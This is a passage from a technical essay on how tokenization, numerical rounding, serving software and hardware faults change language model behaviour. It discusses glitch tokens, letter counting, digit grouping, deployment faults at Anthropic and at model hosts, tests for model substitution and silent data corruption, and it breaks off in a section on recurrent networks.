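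Many glitch tokens also produced different answers across repeated runs at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that no next token was clearly the most likely, so small rounding errors could change which one ranked first. This fits later evidence that rounding mostly matters when the top logits are nearly tied.

### How training leaves some tokens behind

Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text. If e_i is the vector for token i, the gradient of the loss L is

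∂L/∂e_i = Σ ∂L/∂h_t, summed over the positions t where token i appears,

where h_t is the vector that enters the network at position t. For a token that never appears, the sum has no terms. Its vector keeps its random starting value or, if the developers use weight decay, shrinks towards zero. The rest of the network never learns how to handle it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find glitch tokens automatically. If a model has separate tables for input and output vectors, they look for unusually short input vectors. Some models use one table for both purposes, and there the vector of an unseen token does change, because every training step lowers its score as a possible next token. All unseen tokens receive a similar push, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take the average vector u of some tokens that they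 know to be unused, and calculate

1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

for every other token. A value near 0 means that the token's vector points the same way as u.

They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirm a token if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. On the open model OLMo, this found over 90% of the tokens that testing the whole vocabulary found. The measures also closely tracked how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data.

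The best evidence about the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer on the dataset they used to train the model, and the model has very few glitch tokens. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different training data, and their model has many more. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up to the original discovery, also found that GPT-J had more trouble with the strange tokens than the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

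Glitch tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary in the models that Land and Bartolo tested. Many were leftover fragments, like "ing" in the example above. Others came from a single document. For example, the coding model StarCoder2 has several Swiss German words in its vocabulary, including "Ostschwizertütsch", because of one file of solutions to a word game.

### Do current models still have them?

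In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed the token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. By this standard, glitch tokens made up 11.9–19.5% of each model's vocabulary.

This does not mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the two tests differ. Land and Bartolo tested only whether a model could repeat a token, and counted only almost complete failures. Tang and colleagues' test also catches words that a model can use well but cannot spell. The failure rate also depends on more than the vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same tokenizer, failed on 12.4%.

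Some of the failures would matter to users. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but when given "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the replacement that works best on a set of test prompts. On average, 85.1% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tests, though this may overstate the repair's success because the search used prompts of the same three kinds. But accuracy on more practical tasks, such as copying text and answering questions about a named thing, also rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Since the text and the model's weights stayed the same, the choice of tokens must have caused much of the trouble.

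A simpler repair, deleting the final merge of every glitch token, raised the share of failing tokens from 11.9% to 12.7%. Deleting the merge that forms "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8, for example, also stops the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked normally.

Evidence of glitch tokens in the leading closed models is weak. Tang and colleagues say that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 have them too, but cite only forum posts. The post about Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different problem, in which the model was sent the words "see the below" with nothing below them and invented the missing text. The evidence for GPT-5 is clearer. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

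### Counting letters

Until recently, language models confidently gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry", according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Small, older models still do badly on such questions. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did about as well as random guessing, which would score 33%. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

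By November 2025 the leading models could answer the strawberry question, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often the models failed. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

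Larni, Nahed and colleagues (*SyntaxBench*, 2026) tested more systematically whether tokenization causes such errors. They asked open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters how many characters a word has. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that were a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. For example, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

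Words with more tokens are usually longer too, which could explain the decline. Larni and colleagues therefore also tested strings of random letters with the same lengths as the English words. A token covered 3.2 characters on average in the English words but only 1.9 in the random strings. Across all models and tasks, accuracy differed significantly in only 25 of 197 comparisons, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. They should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, so this suggests that long tokens hide some information about spelling.

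Models nevertheless learn a good deal about which characters their tokens contain. DeepSeek-R1-32B correctly judged whether a string contained a given letter 99.4% of the time. Larger models are also better at counting characters. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy after four worked examples was 69.8% with 2 billion parameters and 95.8% with 27 billion.

Another way to test the effect of tokens is to show a model pictures of text instead. *See the Text* (2025) tried this with letter-counting questions on a small model that can read images. Accuracy rose from 58.0% with text to 63.8% with pictures of the same questions, with no change to the weights. The rise is modest, so this model's mistakes probably had other causes too.

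None of these studies shows a general weakness in the strongest models of late 2026. The leading models in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* are a year old, and Larni and colleagues tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Tokens also affect arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse used commas to make the tokenizer group them from the right too. One of their problems looks like this:

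From the left: 830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36

From the right: 8·302·080 + 3·529·456 = 11·831·536

On the second line, each group of the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position (8 + 3, 302 + 529 and 080 + 456). On the first line, the groups don't match up, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added.

Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or $, worked almost as well, so the effect did not depend on familiarity with commas. The extra computation from the added tokens did not explain the improvement either, because separators placed from the left did not help.

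Nearly all the lost accuracy came from problems like the one above, where the answer was longer than either number. With ordinary grouping, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right. When its answer was the right length but wrong, it always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The example suggests why. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, but the answer's first token can hold only three digits, so the fourth moves into the next token, where the model must also add the 1 carried from 208 + 945.

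These figures are out of date, as the models are from March 2023. Even then, GPT-3.5 could largely overcome the problem when examples in the prompt showed it how to rewrite each sum with commas before solving it. Its accuracy was nearly as high as when the sums already had commas. Today's reasoning models routinely write out their working, and would probably have little trouble with sums of this size. Some developers avoided the problem by giving each digit its own token, as in the first two generations of Llama.

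### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

A different problem arises when a prompt stops partway through a token. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates it with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and AB. Suppose a model trains equally often on the texts "AA", "AB" and "BB". Half the texts that begin with A continue with B. But the tokenizer always encodes "AB" as one token, so the token B never follows the token A in training. For a prompt consisting of A,

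P(next letter is B) = 1/2 in the text, but P(next token is B) = 0 for the model.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you going to finish that?* that a small Llama 3.2 model assigns "g" a probability of only 0.002 after " natural language processin". In training, the tokenizer always encoded " processing" as a single token, so the separate tokens " process" and "in" indicate that a different word is coming.

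English prompts seldom end inside a token unless the user stops mid-word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14–25% of its word boundaries fall inside tokens. In most of the tokenizers Xu and colleagues examined, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks in computer code also fall inside tokens. To measure the effect of ending a prompt inside a token, they asked models to repeat a text and supplied the beginning of the repetition.

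| Accuracy of Qwen3-32B | Prompt ends between tokens | Prompt ends inside a token | Inside a token, with ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 100% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 100% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 100% |

ByteSampler, the remedy in the last column, accounts for every valid token sequence that covers the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the prompt's end. It needs only about one extra pass through the model per prompt.

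Larger models were no better at this, and often worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text, and so give "g" an even lower probability of coming next. Users of chat programs rarely notice the problem, because a special token separates their message from the model's answer. It still affects tools that complete unfinished text or code, unless the provider corrects for it.

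### Unusual splits of the same text

Models find it easier to read text that is split unusually than to continue writing after such a split, which is where the partial-token problem arises. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models the same questions with the text split normally, at random, or into single characters. The table shows the score with the normal split and the change in percentage points with each of the other two.

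| Test and model | Normal split | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | −3.7 | −7.3 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | −11.6 | −24.0 |
| MMLU, OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | −16.3 | −29.1 |
| Easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.4% | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.3% | −12.6 | −21.5 |
| Easy science questions, OLMo 2 7B | 85.4% | −37.0 | −49.0 |

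Qwen performed almost as well on text split into single letters as on normally split text, although its tokenizer rarely splits ordinary text that way. With the same letter-by-letter split, OLMo lost more than half its score on the easy science questions. So even among language models of similar size, some handle unusual splits much worse than others.

These experiments change the split after training, so they can't show how a model would differ if its developers had chosen another vocabulary. Training many large models to find out would be very expensive. Comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't would be misleading, because the first group is more common in the training text.

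Lesci and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. BPE adds strings to the vocabulary in order and stops at a size K that the developers choose. The last few strings added and the first few left out are therefore very similar, apart from whether they have a token. If the probability a model gives to such strings jumps at K, having a token must have caused the jump. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare people just above and just below the cutoff for a scholarship. The method measures the effect only for strings near the cutoff, not for very common words.

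### Models that read bytes

Some models have no learned vocabulary and instead read the bytes in which computers store text. For them, "unhappiness" is 11 bytes instead of three tokens. Larni and colleagues note that earlier models of this kind, such as ByT5, do better on tasks about individual characters. However, longer sequences take more computation. Land and Bartolo wrote in 2024 that special architectures could offset some of this extra computation, but that developers had not widely adopted them. Later research includes *Bolmo* (2025), which is about "byteifying" language models.

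A model that takes bytes as input avoids learned merges, but it still has to learn which bytes belong together, because in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so a byte-level model would normally leave their vectors untrained. This should do no harm, since ordinary input won't contain them either.

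### Is tokenization an implementation detail?

Marr put the choice of numerals at the algorithmic level, so by his standard tokenization belongs there too. He argued that every representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. In the same way, a long token presents a common string as a unit but hides its letters. Grouping digits from the right lines up the thousands, but grouping them from the left does not.

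Tokenization also differs from number formats and kernels in that a tokenizer turns the same text into the same numbers on any chip. Moving a model to another type of GPU may change an occasional token, but giving it another company's tokenizer would produce nonsense, because the numbers would stand for different strings. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models learn to model both language and their tokenizer.

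Tokenization can be called an implementation detail partly because engineers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, with a different algorithm and often different data, and then reuse it. GPT-J and Phi-2 use tokenizers taken from GPT-2, and the tokenizer in OpenAI's gpt-oss models extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Engineers also choose tokenizers partly for efficiency, since fewer tokens mean less computation.

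A more theoretical argument is that the task itself does not involve tokens. A language model should assign probabilities to texts, and the probability of a text s is

P(s) = Σ p(t), summed over all token sequences t that spell s.

Two models with completely different vocabularies could in principle give every text the same probability. From this point of view, tokens are just a means of computing that probability, and a model that fails on "fortawesome" but not on "fort awesome" does its task badly.

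This argument shows that tokenization lies below the computational level, which describes the task, but not that it belongs at the lowest level, because different algorithms can also perform the same task. The engineering argument is also weaker than it looks, since a tokenizer can be freely swapped only before training. Afterwards, even Tang and colleagues' repair can only choose among tokens already in the model's vocabulary.

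The algorithmic classification is therefore the better one. It means that the equations researchers usually publish describe only part of the algorithm. A fuller version is

z = f_θ(T(x)),

where x is the text, T the tokenizer, f_θ the network and z the logits. Land and Bartolo could identify likely glitch tokens from the tokenizer and the weights, without knowing anything about the hardware. Glitch tokens are then no evidence against reading (c), the claim that hardware adds nothing to the prediction of behaviour once the algorithm is known. Someone who counts the tokenizer as implementation would have to treat them as counterexamples.

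## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Unlike most laboratory studies, companies that run models for the public change many things at once, and their users rarely know which chip, program or settings produced an answer. Records from these services show that details of how a network's equations are computed sometimes affect users, but that many of the largest effects have more ordinary causes, such as a badly formatted prompt.

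### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes in unusual detail three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for answers of the same quality from all of them.

| Fault | Hardware | Models and share of requests | What users saw |
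|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers, from 5 August | Servers set up for very long prompts | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Wrong server configuration, from 25 August | TPUs | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens, from late August | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4; share not published | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

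The routing fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short prompts to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. On Amazon's service, no more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

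Anthropic's tests missed these faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The first fault was hard to detect because a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruined every answer it touched. That is less than the usual sampling error on a test of 500 questions.

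### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler error has a longer history, beginning with number formats. Claude chooses each token by top-p sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps only enough of the top ones for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. The models run on tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange data to produce the ranking.

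The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into chip instructions, is allowed by default to carry out some steps in FP32 to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

A simplified example (not Anthropic's code) shows how this can happen. Suppose one step calculates the highest probability in FP32 as 0.5012, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step reads the probabilities in BF16, the top token's probability is rounded to 0.5, because neighbouring BF16 numbers in this range are about 0.004 apart. That is below the 0.5012 threshold, so the second step removes the most probable token.

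Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that this sometimes happened at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. The code found the most probable tokens with an approximate "top-k" operation, which is faster than an exact one but can make mistakes about the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

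Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other steps to FP32, at a small cost in efficiency.

### Defects and permitted variation

Anthropic describes the precision mismatch as "expected behavior" of the compiler setting, whereas the top-k results were wrong. This difference matters for whether levels of analysis are independent. A defect is a departure from a program's specification, while permitted variation is a difference between programs that all meet the specification, such as two kernels that add the same numbers in different orders.

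Only permitted variation bears directly on reading (c). If B(h) is the behaviour of machine h, reading (c) claims that

if h₁ and h₂ both carry out algorithm A, then B(h₁) = B(h₂).

A counterexample to the claim would be two machines that both carry out A but behave differently. A defective machine does not carry out A, so its behaviour cannot refute the claim, just as a cash register with a stuck key does not refute Marr's account of addition.

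Which category a case falls into depends on the specification. XLA's rules permitted the precision mismatch, but Anthropic's sampling code was supposed to consider the most probable token, so the result was a defect by that standard. If a specification demanded exact real-number arithmetic, every rounding error would be a defect and no computer would carry out the algorithm. Reading (c) would then be true but useless. Engineers usually accept any result within some tolerance, so results can vary without being defects.

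A company that runs a model at another temperature, or adds its own text to the prompt, may be correctly running a different algorithm. Many differences between services are of this type, rather than defects like those described above or permitted variation.

### The same weights at different hosts

Hosts are companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of 11 hosts on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

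CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was using an old version of the server program vLLM, which ignored the user's request for long reasoning and always used the medium setting. After an update, Azure also scored 93.3%, so its four lost problems came from the reasoning setting, not from rounding.

Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares hosts with its own copy of each model, which runs the official weights with the settings that the developer recommends. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* defines a host's overall score as

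100 × ⅓ (s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + s₃/r₃),

where s is the host's score and r the reference copy's on tests of tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. A tool call is a request from the model to an outside program, such as a search engine. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its overall score would be 86.

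In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts with accuracies from 78% to 104% of the reference. Artificial Analysis identified mostly non-numerical causes for such differences. Hosts parsed tool calls differently, and some produced far less reasoning at the same requested setting. For another model, GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning, because they cut the model off before it finished. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences are not inevitable.

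### What Moonshot found when it checked its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, built its own test after users complained about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host. It measures how well the host agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call a tool, using the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. It separately counts how many calls have the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025.

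| Host | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | about 84% between its own runs | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's service agreed only about 84% of the time because it samples tokens at random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Low scores on the two measures also suggest different causes. Together called tools at about the right times but often in the wrong format, while Groq usually got the format right but often called tools at the wrong times. A host can guarantee the format by blocking every token that would break it, so a perfect format score is weak evidence that the model itself is running correctly.

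vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one set of failures to their source. Kimi K2 initially made only 218 successful tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. Most of the trouble lay in the chat template, the rule that turns a conversation into a single text for the model to continue:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
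- vLLM turned an empty message into a list, and the template then printed the list's computer code in the prompt.
- vLLM also threw away complete tool calls if the model labelled them "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

After Moonshot corrected the chat template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000 with no change to the weights. Formatting the prompt outside vLLM had already removed most of the failures, which is good evidence that the template caused them. A chat template formats the prompt before the network receives any numbers, so it belongs to the algorithm, as the tokenizer does.

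*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, attributes many of the low scores that users reported to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons at length.

### Separating rounding from settings

Outsiders cannot easily separate these causes by comparing hosts, because they do not control the servers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on one GPU with five popular server programs and a reference program. They used the same FP16 weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, on a test of school mathematics (GSM8K). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers.

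They then changed one feature of a program at a time.

| Change, for the same DeepSeek model | Test | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama: remove an extra token from the start of the prompt | GSM8K | +7.35 |
| Ollama: switch off a penalty for repeating words | GSM8K | +11.67 |
| Ollama: switch off prefix caching | GPQA | +3.54 |
| llama.cpp: switch off prefix caching | GPQA | −0.51 |
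| LMDeploy: break ties in favour of the lowest token ID | GPQA | −3.54 |

The extra token and the repetition penalty change the algorithm, and together they can account for the 16.6-point gap. The algorithm permits the other changes. Prefix caching saves the results for the beginning of a prompt for reuse, which changes how the program divides up the prompt and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens had identical logits, LMDeploy's choice between them depended on a race between cores, so it was arbitrary.

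The version of GPQA used here, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, so 3.54 points is seven questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical change that consistently raised or lowered scores. This fits the evidence from batch sizes, where rounding changed many answers but left average quality about the same. They also found that the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between programs, though hidden settings may account for some of the difference.

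### Does a service run the model it names?

A host can save money by secretly compressing a model or replacing it with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service, Q, and from a trusted copy, P. If k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, the test calculates

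D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)],

where each E is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but one from each match in only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If P and Q are the same distribution, D should be close to zero.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 services for Meta's Llama models matched the official weights, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But the test cannot identify the cause of a difference, and the result also depends on what counts as faithful. Gao and colleagues accepted a service if it matched the weights in either FP32 or FP16, so they allowed variation between those formats but not 8-bit compression.

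Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, permit much more, including 8-bit and 4-bit weights, various temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Their test scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the named model had written it:

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²),

where s_t is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the surprise the model would expect on average, and σ_t² is the variance. The test first finds the temperature that brings the total of the z scores closest to zero, because an honest host's settings tend to shift all its answers together. It then counts the answers that still have z above 3. A host fails if it has more of these than the named model would normally produce under any permitted configuration.

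With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly failed 26 ordinary hosts at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution in at least 69% of trials in 13 of 16 settings. In a comparison on short answers, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions once the testers allowed for the same range of configurations. Permitting more variation therefore makes cheating harder to detect. Even API-TAIL failed one host in 79–99% of trials, although that host openly adds its own system prompt.

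Some services seem to misstate what they run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one service, the answers labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from those of the official models.

### When the chip gets the sum wrong

A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a machine that sometimes calculated a size of 0 for files that were not empty. The software then skipped those files, and data went missing. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips caused by cosmic rays.

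The damage depends on which bit is wrong. If a weight is 1/64 (0.015625) in BF16, flipping its last fraction bit gives about 0.01575, a smaller change than many that quantization makes. Flipping its highest exponent bit gives about 5 × 10³⁶, which would dominate any sum that included it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) confirms that bit positions, kernels and stages of training differ in sensitivity, and that a fault in one place can damage the whole run.

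Long training runs use thousands of chips, so they regularly encounter hardware faults that silently corrupt data. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report that these faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days, and that Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini. They also trained models on 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of such faults. Even on the worst machine, the errors never exceeded about 5% of the size of the gradient. During pretraining, the loss was almost the same as on a healthy machine, but the weights gradually drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine.

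Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers no more than a change of random seed would cause. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above 0%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. On other machines the loss made similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. *TrainSDC* (2026) likewise found that some errors fade while others do lasting damage, and that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful.

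Silent data corruption is a defect, so it is not evidence against reading (c), but engineers can find it hard to distinguish from other problems. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild* that hardware faults in ByteDance's training systems often look like software errors. Ordinary rounding differences between healthy machines also make the corruption harder to detect. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the order of every operation, so that healthy machines gave identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

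## Does hardware decide which algorithms are developed?

The cases so far start from an existing model design and change something beneath it. Reading (d), the claim that hardware does not influence which algorithms are developed, concerns the earlier stage when researchers decide what to build. Sara Hooker, then at Google, thought hardware had a large influence at that stage. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

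### Ideas that waited for a machine

Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

The main example is deep learning. By Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it twice. They had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and trained them with backpropagation by 1989, but most of the field did not see deep networks as promising until about three decades after the algorithms existed. Hooker largely blames the hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do a few complicated things at a time, while neural networks need a huge number of simple multiplications and additions. GPUs,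 which were developed for graphics, are good at this, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software can have a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker suggests that this helped rule-based AI stay popular. But the research also influenced the software, because John McCarthy created LISP for that kind of research.

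The deep learning case is stronger, but hardware was not the only thing that changed. Researchers also gained much larger collections of labelled images and better training methods. Google's network ran on CPUs, so the old hardware made deep learning very expensive but not impossible.

### Operations per byte

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Which step takes longer depends on the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved.

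Suppose a chip multiplies two n × n matrices in BF16, which uses two bytes per number. Each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is about 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each input and writes each output only once, it moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes only 2n² operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix.

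| | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | For n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix × matrix | 2n³ | 6n² | n/3 | 1,365 |
| Matrix × vector | 2n² | about 2n² | about 1 | about 1 |

Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ BF16 operations per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and its memory supplies about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. The chip must therefore do about 280 operations for each byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A large matrix-matrix product involves nearly five times that many, but a matrix-vector product involves only one, so it can use only about 0.4% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, however well the kernel is written.

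A server can perform more operations per byte by multiplying the same weight matrix by many vectors at once, one for each request. With 64 requests and n = 4,096, the ratio rises to about 62 operations per byte. This is a major reason servers process requests in batches, and batching is why other people's prompts can change an answer.

The chips therefore reward algorithms that consist mostly of large matrix multiplications and penalize those that move a lot of data for each calculation.

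### Why capsule networks ran badly

Capsule networks are an alternative to convolutional networks for recognizing images, meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit together into wholes. They include unusual operations, such as "routing by agreement", in which groups of units pass information to the groups whose outputs agree with theirs.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two Google researchers who worked on these networks, reported in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that the main operation ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Software for those chips relies on a small number of hand-tuned kernels. A blog summary with the same title (2019) explains that the fastest solution was to rearrange the data so that existing kernels could process it, which meant copying about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed. If the number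 of useful operations stays the same, this reduces the operations per byte to about one hundredth.

Software could also generate new kernels automatically, but not reliably. After an hour of searching, the code it generated for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, it took about 17 minutes to find a kernel faster than a hand-written one, and a full network would need many such kernels. The obstacle was therefore partly the chip and partly the lack of good software for anything unusual.

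### Transformers and recurrent networks

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary, or state:

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t).

Here x_t is the vector for token t, h_t is the state after reading it, W and U are weight matrices and φ is an activation function. The network cannot compute h_100 until it has h_99, so for a single text, the multiplication by W is a long series of matrix-vector products. Training on many texts at once raises the number of operations per byte, but the steps must still run in order.

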